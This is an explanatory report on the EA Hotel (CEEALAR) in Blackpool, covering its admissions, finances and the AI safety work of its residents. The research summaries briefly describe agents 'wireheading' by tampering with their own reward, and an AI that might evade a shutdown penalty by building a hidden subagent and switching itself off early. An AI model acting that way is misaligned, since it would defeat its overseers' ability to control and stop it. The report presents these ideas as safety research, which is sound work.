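# AI safety researchers at the EA Hotel (CEEALAR) in Blackpool and what they produced

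## The hotel and how AI safety researchers came to stay there

The Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research (CEEALAR), formerly the EA Hotel, is a charity in Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England. It gives people free or cheap room and board while they study, do research or start projects. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and then to act on it. Many of them consider advanced artificial intelligence one of the most serious future dangers, and a large share of the hotel's residents have come to work on AI safety, which covers technical and political efforts to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

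Greg Colbourn founded the hotel with money he had made in cryptocurrency. In *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years*, Colbourn (2018) announced that he had bought a 17-bedroom hotel with a dining room, lounge and bar for £130,000, and that he would cover the first year's running costs himself. The EA Hotel team explained in a fundraising post in early 2019 that Blackpool was cheap because less expensive foreign holidays had drawn visitors away, and the council refused many owners permission to turn their hotels into housing, so many stood empty. Effective altruists clustered in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where high rents led them to take safe paid jobs. Colbourn bet that some of them would do more good if somebody paid for their bed and meals.

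He had AI safety people in mind from the start. He had recently attended the AI Safety Camp in Gran Canaria, where newcomers to the field spent ten days on research projects, and he saw some overlap between the people there and his likely guests. He also listed AI among the subjects guests might come to teach themselves. The hotel could only take people whose work needed only a desk and an internet connection, and much AI safety work needs little else.

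In June 2020 the hotel became a registered charity under its present name. By then Colbourn also owned the building next door, which he had bought at auction for £47,000 of his own money, as he told worried donors in the comments on CEEALAR (2019), *EA Hotel Fundraiser 5*. Expanding into it raised capacity by 70%, according to CEEALAR's announcement of a new director, Attila Ujvari, who took over in July 2025. Ujvari was the first full-time, salaried director. Colbourn had run the hotel unpaid, and mostly part-time.

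### A stay from application to departure

Applicants fill in a form about their project, their dates and why a stay would matter to the work. According to CEEALAR's website in September 2025, the community manager or any one trustee could approve a stay of up to 30 days. For longer stays, one of them interviewed promising applicants by video and sent a report to a committee of trustees, advisers and the manager, who scored each case. A majority of the trustees and advisers on the case made the decision, but any trustee could veto an applicant.

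The committee scored applicants by comparing the good it expected their work to do with the good that the cost of their stay would do as a donation to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty. When the hotel had space, the work only had to do as much good as the donation, but the committee required more as rooms filled. CEEALAR put the cost of hosting someone at under £1,100 a month. A three-month stay would therefore pass, if there was space, when the committee expected it to do at least as much good as donating about £3,300 to GiveDirectly.

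CEEALAR did not explain there how a scorer converts a plan to study machine learning into an equivalent amount of cash transfers. The score must depend largely on what the scorer already believes. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone, and that one more researcher has even a tiny chance of helping to prevent it, will pass almost any competent AI safety applicant at that price. Colbourn's 2018 benchmark was nominally stricter. He hoped that a resident would produce more value in a year than £5,700 given to the most effective charity, though he did not formally require this. He expected one major success to justify the whole project.

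Applicants also had to pass a check on their conduct. In early 2025, CEEALAR's managers, advisers and trustees vetted everyone together with the community health team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a central organisation in the movement. That team deals with interpersonal problems and misconduct.

Successful applicants get vegan food, a place to work and a bedroom, which they may share with one other person. Colbourn originally promised that staff would do all the cooking, cleaning and laundry, but residents now take turns cooking dinner. In return for their stay, residents pledge to work towards doing the most good they can, but they don't have to deliver a paper or a finished project.

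The financial terms have changed a good deal. The table compares the rules from around 2019, mostly taken from CEEALAR (2019), *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7*, with those on CEEALAR's application page in April 2026.

| | Around 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible work | Any effective altruist cause | AI safety, other global catastrophic risks, the long-term future |
| Length of stay | Up to two years in the founding plan | Six weeks at first, then extensions of up to three months each, to a limit of twelve months |
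| Resident's contribution | Voluntary for six weeks; then at least £12 a day from anyone with a salary or over two years' savings | £0–900 a month on a sliding scale |
| Cash stipend | £30 a week for grantees | For some, according to need and the importance of the project |
| Reporting | Weekly talk with the management | Compulsory survey at the end of the stay |

The most that CEEALAR asks of a subsidised resident, or "grantee", has risen from £12 a day, about £360 a month, to about £900 a month. "Patrons", the other class of guest, pay at least £30 a night, or about £900 a month, so a grantee at the top of the scale gets little or no discount on a patron's basic rate. Grantees at the bottom of the scale still get a free bed and free meals, as they did in 2018.

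The first stay has also become shorter. It could last 90 days as late as early 2025, and is now six weeks. That is not long for someone retraining from another career, so for many AI safety residents the most important assessment now comes when they ask for an extension. CEEALAR bases its decision on their progress, their contribution to the community and their fit with its strategy. By then the staff have lived alongside them for weeks and know far more about them than they could learn from a form and a video call.

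### The share of residents in AI safety

By November 2019, guests had spent a combined total of about 7,600 days at the hotel, by CEEALAR's count. People working on AI safety or other existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) accounted for about 45% of that total, or roughly 3,400 days, which is a little over nine years of one person's time. The share for AI safety alone may have been lower, because the category included other risks.

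In 2023 the operations manager, answering questions for Colbourn on the charitable funding website Manifund, wrote that between a third and half of the guests at any one time tended to be working on AI safety. This is a rough impression of headcount and covers only AI, so it is not evidence of a fall from 45%.

CEEALAR changed its stated purpose in the same year. *Celebrating 2023* (CEEALAR, 2024) lists among the year's successes a new focus on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could kill or harm a large part of humanity, such as advanced AI or an engineered pandemic. More than 95% of recent applicants already worked on such risks, so the new focus was at least as much a response to the applicant pool as an influence on it.

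A comment under that post helps explain why they applied. JuliaHP, who had stayed there with the AI alignment group Orthogonal, wrote that she knew many capable young people who needed a year or two to learn the field. She said they had no record of achievement to show a grantmaker, and needed food, housing and company more than a salary while they learned. She was a satisfied guest, but the need she described is real in a field that many people enter by teaching themselves.

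In July 2024, CEEALAR used its *2024 Update* to announce a season devoted to AI safety, called "AI Winter" after the term for slumps in AI research funding. From September to the end of the year, the charity would focus its outreach and events on AI safety, while still considering applicants from other fields. It later extended the season to the end of January 2025 and invited people in technical research, conceptual research, policy, outreach and field building. The hotel could hold up to 30 guests, who would pay what they could. Some would stay for the whole season and others would come for a workshop or a hackathon. Two staff members and some volunteers ran the season on top of their usual work, and they openly asked for help.

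### Costs and funders

Colbourn's first estimate of the cost, £5,700 per person per year, proved fairly accurate. In November 2019 CEEALAR put hospitality at about £80 a week per resident, plus the £30 stipend, or about £5,720 a year. Total spending up to then was about £110,400 over those 7,600 person-days, or roughly £102 a week per resident. These weekly figures exclude the price of the building.

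Later figures are less consistent. Late in 2023 CEEALAR told donors that the hotel cost £12,500 a month to run for an average of 20 grantees, or £625 each. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the charity shows spending of £196,160 in the year to October 2023, which is over £16,000 a month, or about £820 each for 20 people. The lower figure may exclude building work and other irregular costs. Spending fell to £165,580 the following year, but there were also fewer grantees. They filled only 56% of the available places, partly because money was short, according to CEEALAR's *Annual Report 2023/24*. If that percentage refers to the 27 places CEEALAR advertised in 2024, there were about 15 grantees, at around £900 each a month.

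Even £900 is far less than the $5,500 a month that CEEALAR gave as the average cost of supporting an independent researcher in effective altruism. The two sums cover different things, since a grant of that size has to serve as an income. But for someone who only needs to get through six months of study, the hotel is much cheaper.

Although the hotel was cheap, it kept running out of money. In October 2019 Colbourn was preparing to tell residents to start paying rent or leave. EA Grants, a programme run by CEA, declined to cover general costs. Its evaluator, Nicole Ross, publicly cited the hotel's management, including its choice of guests and projects. She also cited the risk of trouble among people living together and the handling of a staffing issue and some press coverage. Colbourn thought the point about press coverage was unfair. Julia Wise of CEA added that she did not mean that anything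 had gone badly wrong, and that most projects get no grant. The Long-Term Future Fund, another grantmaker in the movement, also turned the hotel down that year. Small donors kept it open through the winter.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund later became the largest single donor, having given over $80,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. When CEEALAR failed to win a grant from the fund in 2023, it had less than four months' money left. It appealed to the public, and Colbourn pledged to match donations up to £25,000. The appeal missed its target but gave CEEALAR more time. CEEALAR had little more than a month's money left when the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave it an emergency grant. The EA Infrastructure Fund then paid for a further year. CEEALAR announced the AI Winter in the same post that thanked the two funds. Whatever the staff's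 own convictions, they had good financial reasons to lean towards AI safety, since a fund for that field had just saved the hotel.

### The 2025 appeal and the planned fellowship

In August 2025 the trustees wrote that operating expenses were covered until the middle of 2026. Three months later, *CEEALAR (EA Hotel) Needs a New Roof* (CEEALAR, Ujvari and EP, 2025) reported that the hotel had about four months' money left, enough to last until roughly March 2026. The hotel also needed £30,000 at once because the nineteenth-century building's original roof was in danger of collapse.

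The larger sums in the appeal are inconsistent. It gives the full budget for 2026 as £270,000 and the funding gap as £330,000, or about 90% of the budget, but 90% of £270,000 is £243,000. The £330,000 may include reserves, since CEEALAR also wanted to build up 18 months' running costs, but the appeal does not explain the difference. The £270,000 budget was about 60% more than the charity spent in the year to October 2024.

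Part of the increase was for new programmes. The main one was a three-month AI safety fellowship for 10 to 15 people with backgrounds in policy, law, operations or technical work. Fellows would have mentors, expert talks and some free time for their own collaborations. The fellowship was a departure for the hotel, whose founder had liked the idea of a "slightly anarchic" place, and CEEALAR asked its readers whether it should focus on structured programmes or open-ended stays.

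SecularSquirrel, a commenter, argued for keeping the hotel as it was, saying that effective altruism already had plenty of AI safety fellowships but lacked somewhere to work "without constantly performing for funders". The commenter expected some residents to slack off, but thought the hotel was cheap enough to afford this, and that taking more people would make it more likely to find the exceptional few. Sasha Cooper, a former trustee, saw no harm in running programmes occasionally, but thought that replacing open stays with them would lose much of the value the hotel added. He also acknowledged that CEEALAR might have to do what funders would pay for.

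CEEALAR replied frankly that subsidised housing for self-directed people is "vague and hard to evaluate", whereas funders can see what they are paying for in a fellowship with assessments and tracked outcomes. It also had a case for structure apart from funding. People already doing solid work gain most from being left to it, while career changers and recent graduates may drift without a timetable. Most of the hotel's grantees are at an early stage, which favours structure. Yet on its 2026 application page CEEALAR looks for people who will "thrive with autonomy and light structure", and a fellowship would help those people least.

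Others asked whether CEEALAR would merely copy MATS, a selective programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Chris Leong, a former resident, thought CEEALAR would learn more by trying structured programmes but did not want a "knock-off MATS". Peter Barnett answered that MATS had become very hard to get into, and that imitations would give people who narrowly missed a place a chance to prove themselves. Ryan Kidd, who helps lead MATS, agreed and offered resources and accreditation for a Blackpool version, and Ujvari promised to get in touch the following week.

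In April 2026, about a month after its money was due to run out, CEEALAR was still inviting applications, so it had evidently found more money or made what it had last longer. The application page describes an open residency for a community of 15 to 20, with independent work and optional group activities, and does not mention the £330,000 or the fellowship. One sign of the new thinking is that CEEALAR may now wait until eight weeks before an applicant's proposed arrival to decide, so that it can choose residents who will overlap and work well together.

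## Papers and posts written by residents

Some residents who worked on AI safety spent their stay reading, taking courses or talking. Those who wrote up their ideas mostly posted them on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. These two linked discussion sites host much of the informal research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Only approved members can post on the Alignment Forum. When the EA Hotel first listed its residents' work, in March 2019, all the AI safety research on the list consisted of posts.

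Much of the residents' writing concerned decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. This matters for AI because one program may be able to predict another by reading its code or running a copy, and the usual rules for choosing well give odd results when someone has already predicted the choice.

### Blackmail as a game of Chicken

Linda Linsefors came to the hotel after losing the motivation to do research alone in Sweden. In *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, which she wrote during her stay, she argued that people who study the Prisoner's Dilemma should pay similar attention to another simple game, Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both cooperated. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants to go straight while the other swerves, but a driver who is sure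 the other will go straight does better to swerve. A player who convincingly commits to going straight therefore beats a sensible opponent, unless the opponent has made the same commitment, in which case they crash.

Linsefors claimed that blackmail is essentially the same game, and gave numbers for an example:

| | Victim would give in | Victim would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer makes the threat | Blackmailer gains 1, victim loses 2 | Both lose 10 |
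| Blackmailer makes no threat | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

The payoffs support her claim. A victim who believes the threat loses 2 by giving in and 10 by refusing, so giving in is better. A blackmailer who expects a refusal would lose 10 by going ahead, and so does better to leave the victim alone. Whoever is first to make a commitment that the other believes gets their way. Linsefors acknowledged that the match with Chicken is not exact. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins something, whereas a victim who refuses to give in only avoids a loss.

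The model does not fit threats that the blackmailer loses nothing by carrying out, which create a different game. Linsefors thought such threats were rare, since carrying one out usually uses up something of value. If the blackmailer would profit from the harmful act, she considered the demand closer to a trade. A reader tested this with an act worth 1 to one person and -100 to another, where demanding 90 to refrain sounds a lot like blackmail. Linsefors answered that this case mixes the two. Offering the first person something better than the 1 is a trade, and threatening to call off that deal unless the price goes up is blackmail. By this reasoning, any trade contains a game of Chicken, because either side can threaten to walk away.

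Another reader objected that real blackmail is more like poker than a table with four cells. The blackmailer can publish a secret, keep it quiet or ask for money, the victim can make a counter-offer, and neither knows everything about the other's position. Linsefors replied that the order of moves stops mattering if each player chooses a policy in advance that covers every situation that might arise. This reply deals with timing but not with hidden information or the range of possible demands.

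Her table also assumes that the blackmailer will carry out the threat even though doing so lowers the blackmailer's payoff by 10. Under classical game theory, a rational victim should not believe this. Linsefors agreed, but she considered this a flaw in the theory. She saw no reason to call an agent rational if it predictably does worse in such situations because it cannot keep a commitment that would lower its payoff.

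Ellsberg had made the same basic analysis sixty years earlier, in a March 1959 lecture later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968). He drew up a table in which a victim resists or complies and a threatener punishes or accepts. He too saw that the threatener has to make the threat plausible even though carrying it out would hurt them as well. Linsefors's newer contribution was to apply the analysis to agents that can simulate each other. She cited an argument by Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, that such agents are in effect playing a repeated game even if they meet only once. She therefore proposed studying repeated Chicken, asked readers for winning strategies, and considered running a tournament. One reader suggested that repeated blackmail might give the blackmailer a steady income, with the victim paying for each further period of silence. By late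 2019, according to the EA Hotel, Linsefors had rediscovered how much she enjoyed organising and had started to run AI safety events.

### A time penalty for AI

*Optimization Regularization through Time Penalty*, as the EA Hotel listed her other post from this period, proposed a way to build safer AI. A powerful AI that tries to maximise some score may exploit any flaw in the score, and the harder it tries, the more a small flaw matters. One remedy is to penalise the AI for its overall impact on the world. Linsefors thought it almost impossible to define impact without relying on human values, because the world can change in so many ways. She proposed penalising time instead, because it is a single quantity and doesn't depend on anyone's values.

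The AI would maximise U(T) − λT, where T is the time at which it chooses to finish, U(T) is a score for the state of the world at that moment, and λ is a positive number set by the engineer. The score must have an upper and a lower limit. Suppose it runs from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.01 per hour. An AI that reaches a score of 0.90 after ten hours nets 0.80. If another twenty hours would raise the score to 0.99, the net result would fall to 0.69, so the AI does better to finish after ten. It would never continue beyond 100 hours, because the penalty would then exceed the range of the score. In general, the limit is (Umax − Umin)/λ. Linsefors let the AI choose T because its designers would not know in advance when further work would stop being worthwhile.

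The difficulty is that a powerful optimiser would still be running afterwards, with no goal. If it was not quite certain that its time was up, it would keep acting on the shrinking chance that some time remained, and Linsefors expected it to behave more and more strangely. She proposed a bonus for the probability that the AI is off at time T. It would count as off if a person from before the start, shown the world at time T, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors had stopped. Part of the original idea's appeal was that the time penalty needs no human judgement. The shutdown bonus depends on it entirely, and Linsefors said that she would have preferred a definition that did not.

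One commenter warned that the AI might build a powerful subagent and then switch itself off early. The shutdown bonus covers subagents, but only if the imagined human judge would notice them. Another asked how anyone could choose λ safely, and pointed out that the AI's search would not be mild, because it would still look for the very best combination of plan and finishing time. The search is the more serious problem, because a fast AI could do a lot of damage in ten hours. Linsefors did not claim that the penalty would prevent such damage, and she expected it to do little about side effects that nobody had thought to specify.

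In her post, Linsefors credited discussions with John Maxwell, another resident, and with the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong. Maxwell's entry on the hotel's list consists only of online courses, so it doesn't show his part in her post. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* develops a similar idea but penalises thinking instead of time. According to the paper, even a badly specified penalty gives some protection, because an agent that thinks less is also less likely to discover a way round the penalty. Linsefors had preferred to count physical time because she suspected that an AI would find a limit on time harder to evade than a limit on computation.

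### Counterfactuals by forgetting

Chris Leong went to the hotel to work on infinite ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of good or bad. According to the EA Hotel, he found this much harder than he had expected and began to split his time between it and AI safety. In January 2019 he published *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (Leong, 2019), about what it means to say that an agent could have chosen differently when its program and situation determine its choice. He acknowledged the hotel's support at the end of the post.

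His main example is a puzzle called Transparent Newcomb. Someone enters a room with two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is transparent and contains either $1 million or nothing. A perfect predictor has put the million there only if it predicted that the person, on seeing it, would take that box alone. The question is whether a person who sees the million should take just that box or both.

Taking both looks like an easy way to get an extra $1,000. But the predictor is never wrong, so anyone who sees the million is going to take one box. Only one action is consistent with the facts, which leaves nothing to decide. Leong's solution was to forget just enough to restore the choice:

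1. Erase the information about what the person will do. The sight of the million has to go too, because it gives the decision away.
2. List the possibilities that are consistent with what remains. A person who takes one box finds the million and leaves with it. A person who takes both finds the transparent box empty and leaves with $1,000.
3. Compare them. Taking one box is better.

Causal decision theory, the standard approach in philosophy, holds the past fixed and changes only the action, so it compares $1 million with $1,001,000 and recommends taking both boxes. Leong objected that the world with $1,001,000 in it could not exist, because it would need a person who was the one-box type right up to the decision and then magically did the opposite. Functional decision theory, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a centre for theoretical work on AI alignment, changes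 the prediction together with the action and so recommends taking one box. But it still requires imagining that a program gives an answer it does not give. Leong wanted to imagine a slightly different program in a consistent world instead.

An agent can easily forget too much. Leong imagined that anyone who takes one box will then choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while anyone who takes both will choose between nothing and $10 million. An agent that has forgotten everything about how it decides cannot work out how much one-boxing would earn, because some one-boxers would then pick the smaller prize. Leong therefore compared complete policies that cover every choice. The best one-box policy yields $1,002,000 and the best two-box policy yields $10,001,000, so here the agent should take both boxes.

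Leong applied the same method to the "5 and 10" problem, in which an agent that knows its own program must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. An agent that reasons by proving things about itself can reach false conclusions about the option it will not take, and some otherwise plausible designs take the $5. His agent forgets that it always maximises its winnings and remembers only that it takes the $5 with some probability p. It then compares the possible values of p and finds that zero is best.

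In the comments on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, another writer on decision theory agreed about taking one box but saw no need to forget anything. If a perfect predictor cooks you only the dishes it predicts you will eat, you should be the sort of person who refuses food you dislike, even when it is in front of you, because then it will never be served. On this view, an agent can sensibly consider an action it knows it will not take, and a good decision is one that makes bad situations impossible. The commenter also complained that Leong had given no rule for what to forget, and doubted that his method made the original problem any smaller.

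Leong replied that the commenter's approach had a similar gap, since it had no rule for which impossible actions an agent should consider. He wanted to work out how an outside observer could tell whether an agent had chosen well before studying the agent's own reasoning. The commenter accepted that they differed over what to study first, but still thought it was a mistake to start with an observer outside the world. The main weakness of Leong's method is still that it has no rule for what to erase. A person can see what to erase in Transparent Newcomb because they understand the whole puzzle, but an AI would have to work that out from inside it. Leong wrote that he did not know whether he had convinced anyone.

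He later revised the theory. By September 2019 he no longer held that every useful kind of counterfactual must rest on consistent alternative worlds, and described these as one especially useful model. In a case study the EA Hotel published that November, Leong still regarded the forgetting approach as his most promising line of work in AI safety. Six days later he posted *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, in which he called it "incredibly misleading" to think about counterfactuals in terms of erasure. He now preferred to relax the assumption that you saw a full box, rather than forget it, and suppose that either you saw it or the predictor simulated you seeing it. He added that social convention, not mathematics, makes this the natural assumption to relax. One reader, who had written a short program to show that two-boxing was consistent, concluded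 after some discussion that there was no disagreement, because Leong was only trying to justify what people in the field already did.

Leong is not on the hotel's list of new work for April to October 2019, so he probably wrote these revisions after he left. He later offered a $1,000 prize for the best post on whether counterfactuals are circular, meaning that nobody can explain them without using them. The writer TailCalled won it. Leong explained that working on the subject alone was lonely and that good feedback was hard to get. People were still linking to his original post in comments in March 2026.

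### Other work from the first two years

Leong also wrote *Debate AI and the Decision to Release an AI* during his stay, and the EA Hotel included it on the March 2019 list. It connects the question of when to release an AI with debate, a safety technique in which two AI systems argue against each other and a human judges the result.

The same list includes *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, by a resident who chose to remain anonymous. The title is a claim that developers racing to build advanced AI do not always have an incentive to cut back on safety, contrary to a common worry. For example, a developer who would rather lose to a rival than cause a catastrophe has a good reason to be careful. But developers who think a rival's victory would be almost as bad as a catastrophe will still be tempted to hurry.

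The EA Hotel recorded that Davide Zagami co-authored *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* and presented a poster at an AI safety workshop at IJCAI 2019, a large international AI conference. An agent "wireheads" when it tampers with its own reward instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the simplest theoretical models, this cannot happen because the agent is separate from its environment and cannot reach the source of its reward. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so it may be able to alter the mechanism that calculates its reward. Zagami and his co-authors classified ways this can happen when an agent is only partly embedded.

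He worked on the paper at the hotel after attending AI Safety Camp. By November 2019 he was splitting his time between alignment and teaching himself data science and machine learning. The paper was one of two that the hotel counted as published in its first 17 months. The other appears to be an article by Anders Huitfeldt in the *European Journal of Epidemiology* about applying a study's results to a different population.

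Another anonymous resident was more prolific in 2019. Their posts included a question about what researchers assume when they describe an AI by a utility function, a collection of eight short ideas for AI safety research, and *Distance Functions are Hard*. Some residents were sceptical of the field. Magnus Vinding's contribution to the March list was *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, though he was 99% sure he would have written it without the hotel.

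### Research since 2020

CEEALAR's annual reports have given donors fewer details about research. In the *Annual Report 2021/22* the trustees mentioned residents who had won places on research programmes after studying at the hotel, but no papers or posts. Building work had closed the hotel to new grantees from mid-May to the end of July 2022, and it hosted only a limited number for the rest of that financial year. The trustees again emphasised programme places in the *Annual Report 2022/23*. In the following year's report they wrote that grantees had produced AI safety work that "was later published", but gave no titles. This suggests that the grantees did the work during their stays and published it after leaving.

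CEEALAR listed a post on "Free Agents" by Michele Campolo among its achievements for 2023, and described it as the culmination of his research into an AI that learns human values independently. Most alignment methods depend on people to supply the AI's goals, or at least to correct its behaviour. An AI that could work out good values for itself would need less of this, and might notice where its designers were mistaken. But the designers would need some reason to expect it to arrive at values they could accept. If they built in enough guidance to guarantee that, the AI would no longer be very independent.

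Orthogonal launched its organisation and research agenda while staying at the hotel that year. The agenda is a plan for which problems to work on rather than a research result. JuliaHP praised the hotel but wrote that she and many others could work in alignment only because of speculative grants to individuals.

In October 2023, the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshop accepted a paper by a resident who was moving from academic physics into AI safety. CEEALAR cited the acceptance in a fundraising appeal that autumn as an example of what a single month at the hotel could produce, but didn't give the paper's title or the author's name. The paper was accepted during the resident's stay, though an academic physicist would have already known how to do research and write it up before arriving.

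## Courses, organisations, jobs and grants

The biggest AI safety project at the hotel in its first year was a course by RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence), a charity that aimed to make the field cheaper to study and teach. RAISE grew out of a brainstorm by LessWrong readers in the Netherlands. RAISE's *Raising funds to establish a new AI Safety charity* explains that they believed AI safety was short of talented people and that universities were not giving it enough attention. Nine months after the brainstorm, they had finished one pilot lesson.

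### RAISE and why it closed

Toon Alfrink, who founded RAISE, was then an undergraduate with ten to fifteen hours a week to spare and no connections to funders. In *RAISE post-mortem* he recalled that more than 80 people signed up as volunteers, but most did not show up consistently, so he gradually turned to paying people. The money he raised covered about one full-time worker on a low wage, and he never had more than two months' funding in hand. Alfrink spent nearly all his time on overhead and had little left for reviewing the lessons.

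About a year into the project, he moved it to Blackpool. The team had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts, spread over several countries. Free rooms and meals allowed it to take on three more people, bringing it to 4.3 posts in one place. According to the EA Hotel, it then produced material four times as fast. The team had not quite tripled in size, so if that figure is right, each person was also getting more done. In November 2018 it lost all its outside funding. The team kept going at nearly full strength because its members had so few expenses, and three weeks later it won an experimental grant that covered all its costs.

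Davide Zagami, a computer engineering graduate, led the writing and prepared lessons on logic, set theory, computability and inverse reinforcement learning (working out an agent's goals from its behaviour). Hoagy Cunningham, who had studied politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, adapted a series by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and added exercises, as the EA Hotel noted in its early guest biographies. Linda Linsefors, who wrote the posts on blackmail and time penalties, lived in the same house and gave the team feedback. In its first list of results, published that March, EA Hotel (2019) credited the hotel with nearly the entire course.

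Alfrink had hoped that a good course would be enough to attract funding, but a major AI safety research organisation, which asked him not to name it, declined to continue its experimental funding, and the Long-Term Future Fund turned down an application. When Alfrink asked what version of RAISE they would fund, the answer was roughly that they strongly agreed with the aim, but the course was not coming together well enough to justify more work. He received a tentative offer of a personal grant to step back and think about what AI safety needed, which he declined for the sake of his career. Somebody else in the field told him that it already had plenty of low-quality research and needed higher standards more than extra people. RAISE stopped operating in June 2019. By then Alfrink was tired, had run out of money, and thought the project less important than he once had.

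Others had doubted RAISE from the start. In the discussion *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, one commenter liked Alfrink and saw promise in the project, but thought the team lacked the skills for it and had taught the obvious things instead of the useful ones. Another expected the most valuable work in AI safety to come from people asking questions nobody had thought to ask, which is hard to teach. On that view, anyone good enough to contribute much would not need a course.

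The second objection was too broad, since it would count against any introductory course. In November 2021 Alfrink added a note to his post-mortem about the new AGI Safety Fundamentals course in Cambridge, which looked likely to succeed. That course was far easier to produce because its organisers used existing reading material, whereas RAISE had written its own. Alfrink was "honestly perplexed" that neither he nor anyone around him had thought of doing this. If he was right, the hotel's help had a drawback, because it gave RAISE enough cheap labour to keep writing lessons from scratch, when a smaller team might have had to use existing ones.

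The hotel claimed a fairly modest effect. It estimated that without its support, RAISE would have ended eight months sooner, and the people involved would have learned that funders did not want the course but not why. It considered learning the reason valuable. The hotel was hardly a neutral judge, because Alfrink also worked part-time as one of its managers. He next took a job as a software developer at a Dutch government bank, and planned to spend five to ten years preparing for another possible venture.

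### Workshops and unconferences

Linsefors had a doctorate in quantum cosmology and had interned at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before she came to Blackpool. Besides doing research there, she tried web programming and helped run a rationality workshop, among other things. In August 2019 she held an AI safety "Learning By Doing" workshop and a technical unconference, a meeting whose participants draw up the programme. She ran a second workshop in October. An anonymous resident with a recent master's degree in mathematics found the events useful for giving talks and airing ideas, and the workshops gave the resident a reason to spend an afternoon rethinking the alignment problem from the beginning.

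The hotel provided the venue and its cook made the meals, which spared Linsefors much of the organising. According to her case study, none of the events would have happened without the hotel, and she would have continued studying and doing research in Sweden at about 30% of her pace in Blackpool. These particular events plausibly depended on the hotel, but she had already organised an AI Safety Camp before she arrived, so she might well have run something similar elsewhere.

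She planned another unconference at the hotel for 2020, but the pandemic forced her to move it online. *Web-TAISU* (2020) ran for five days in May and kept most of the format. She credited the hotel with giving her the freedom to try projects that led nowhere before she settled on organising, and told CEEALAR (2020) that AI Safety Support, an organisation for people trying to enter the field, "probably would not have existed" without it.

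CEEALAR counted five events on AI safety or existential risk by October 2020, but there may have been only four. It had counted three by October 2019: the two workshops and the August unconference. Its next list added two more, including an "AI Safety Technical Unconference" by Linsefors dated October 2019, which is probably the August event listed again with the wrong month.

The other addition was an unconference on AI strategy and existential risk. Its organiser, David Kristoffersson, was a former software engineer and project manager at Ericsson who now worked for Convergence, a long-term strategy research group. For many of the results, CEEALAR's lists give the probability that they would have happened without the hotel. The figure was 1% for this unconference and 97% for Kristoffersson's collaboration on 14 Convergence publications. The difference makes sense because Convergence existed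 before he came to Blackpool and could write its articles anywhere, while a gathering needs beds, meals and a large room, which the hotel had.

Markus Salmela joined the design team of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI strategy, and organised a series of sessions to test it. The EA Hotel estimated a 15% chance that this would have happened without his stay. He already had contacts on the project, and living within reach of London made it much easier to use them.

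### Self-study

Residents had taken 12 online courses by March 2019, nine of them by John Maxwell. His covered probability, statistical inference, regression, two kinds of time-series analysis, statistical learning, text mining, recommender systems and formal software verification, which uses mathematics to check that a program does what it should. An anonymous resident took the other three. Most of these subjects are general preparation for machine learning. Someone with enough free time could study them at home, and the hotel provided that time. The hotel's list of courses doesn't include an estimate of whether Maxwell would have taken them anyway.

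According to Samuel Knoche's case study, he worked through a standard textbook on statistical learning at the hotel, then taught himself deep learning by reproducing published systems, including DQN, which learns to play video games, and programs that redraw a photograph in the style of a painting. He hoped for a job in machine learning research that would let him donate part of his salary and eventually contribute to AI safety. Without the hotel, he thought he would have become a junior software engineer, joined a coding course or studied more slowly at his parents' home, and that his plans would have taken at least two years longer.

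Over the following year, Knoche put more code online, this time for processing human language. He also published 19 other pieces, mostly about education, economics and his own reading. CEEALAR estimated that nearly all of these each had a 1% chance of appearing without the hotel, which places them among the results that depended most on it. Few had much to do with AI safety, because the hotel lets people direct their own studies.

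Luminita Bogatean took an introductory Python course in 2019, which she had a 20% chance of taking anyway. In 2020, she enrolled in an Open University degree in computing and design.

### ML4Good

ML4Good is the organisation that CEEALAR has the strongest claim to have helped build. It runs short residential courses for people who want to work on AI safety. According to ML4Good (2025), it started in France in 2022 as a project of the group EffiSciences. ML4Good's founder tried hackathons, talks and online courses before concluding that a bootcamp was the cheapest way to get people to commit to AI safety full-time.

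Nia and George, who founded ML4Good's British branch, met at CEEALAR. One had worked in banking and the other in tech, and both had previously been involved in effective altruism only as volunteers. CEEALAR told potential donors in autumn 2023 that an effective altruism grantmaker had funded them that October to launch ML4Good UK, while they were still living there. They held a bootcamp in March 2024 and a ten-day course at CEEALAR that September. One participant, a software engineer who had been interested in AI safety for about two years, wrote in *ML4Good AI Safety Bootcamp Experience Report* that people had come from all over Europe and that the course, room and meals were free.

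One of the two later co-founded ML4Good as a separate organisation. This was presumably Nia, who was one of its two full-time employees in 2025. CEEALAR said that, of all organisations, it had "plausibly had the highest counterfactual impact" on ML4Good, and reported that ML4Good had an 18-month grant to run 18 bootcamps.

Carolina Oliveira, then the other full-time employee, gave Gergő Gaspar the most detailed account of how ML4Good worked in 2025:

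| | ML4Good in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Bootcamps planned for the year | 12 |
| Applications per round | 130–150 |
| Applicants interviewed | About 40 |
| Places per bootcamp | About 20 |
| Average cost of a bootcamp | About €30,000 |
| Lowest and highest costs mentioned | €22,000 and about €40,000 |

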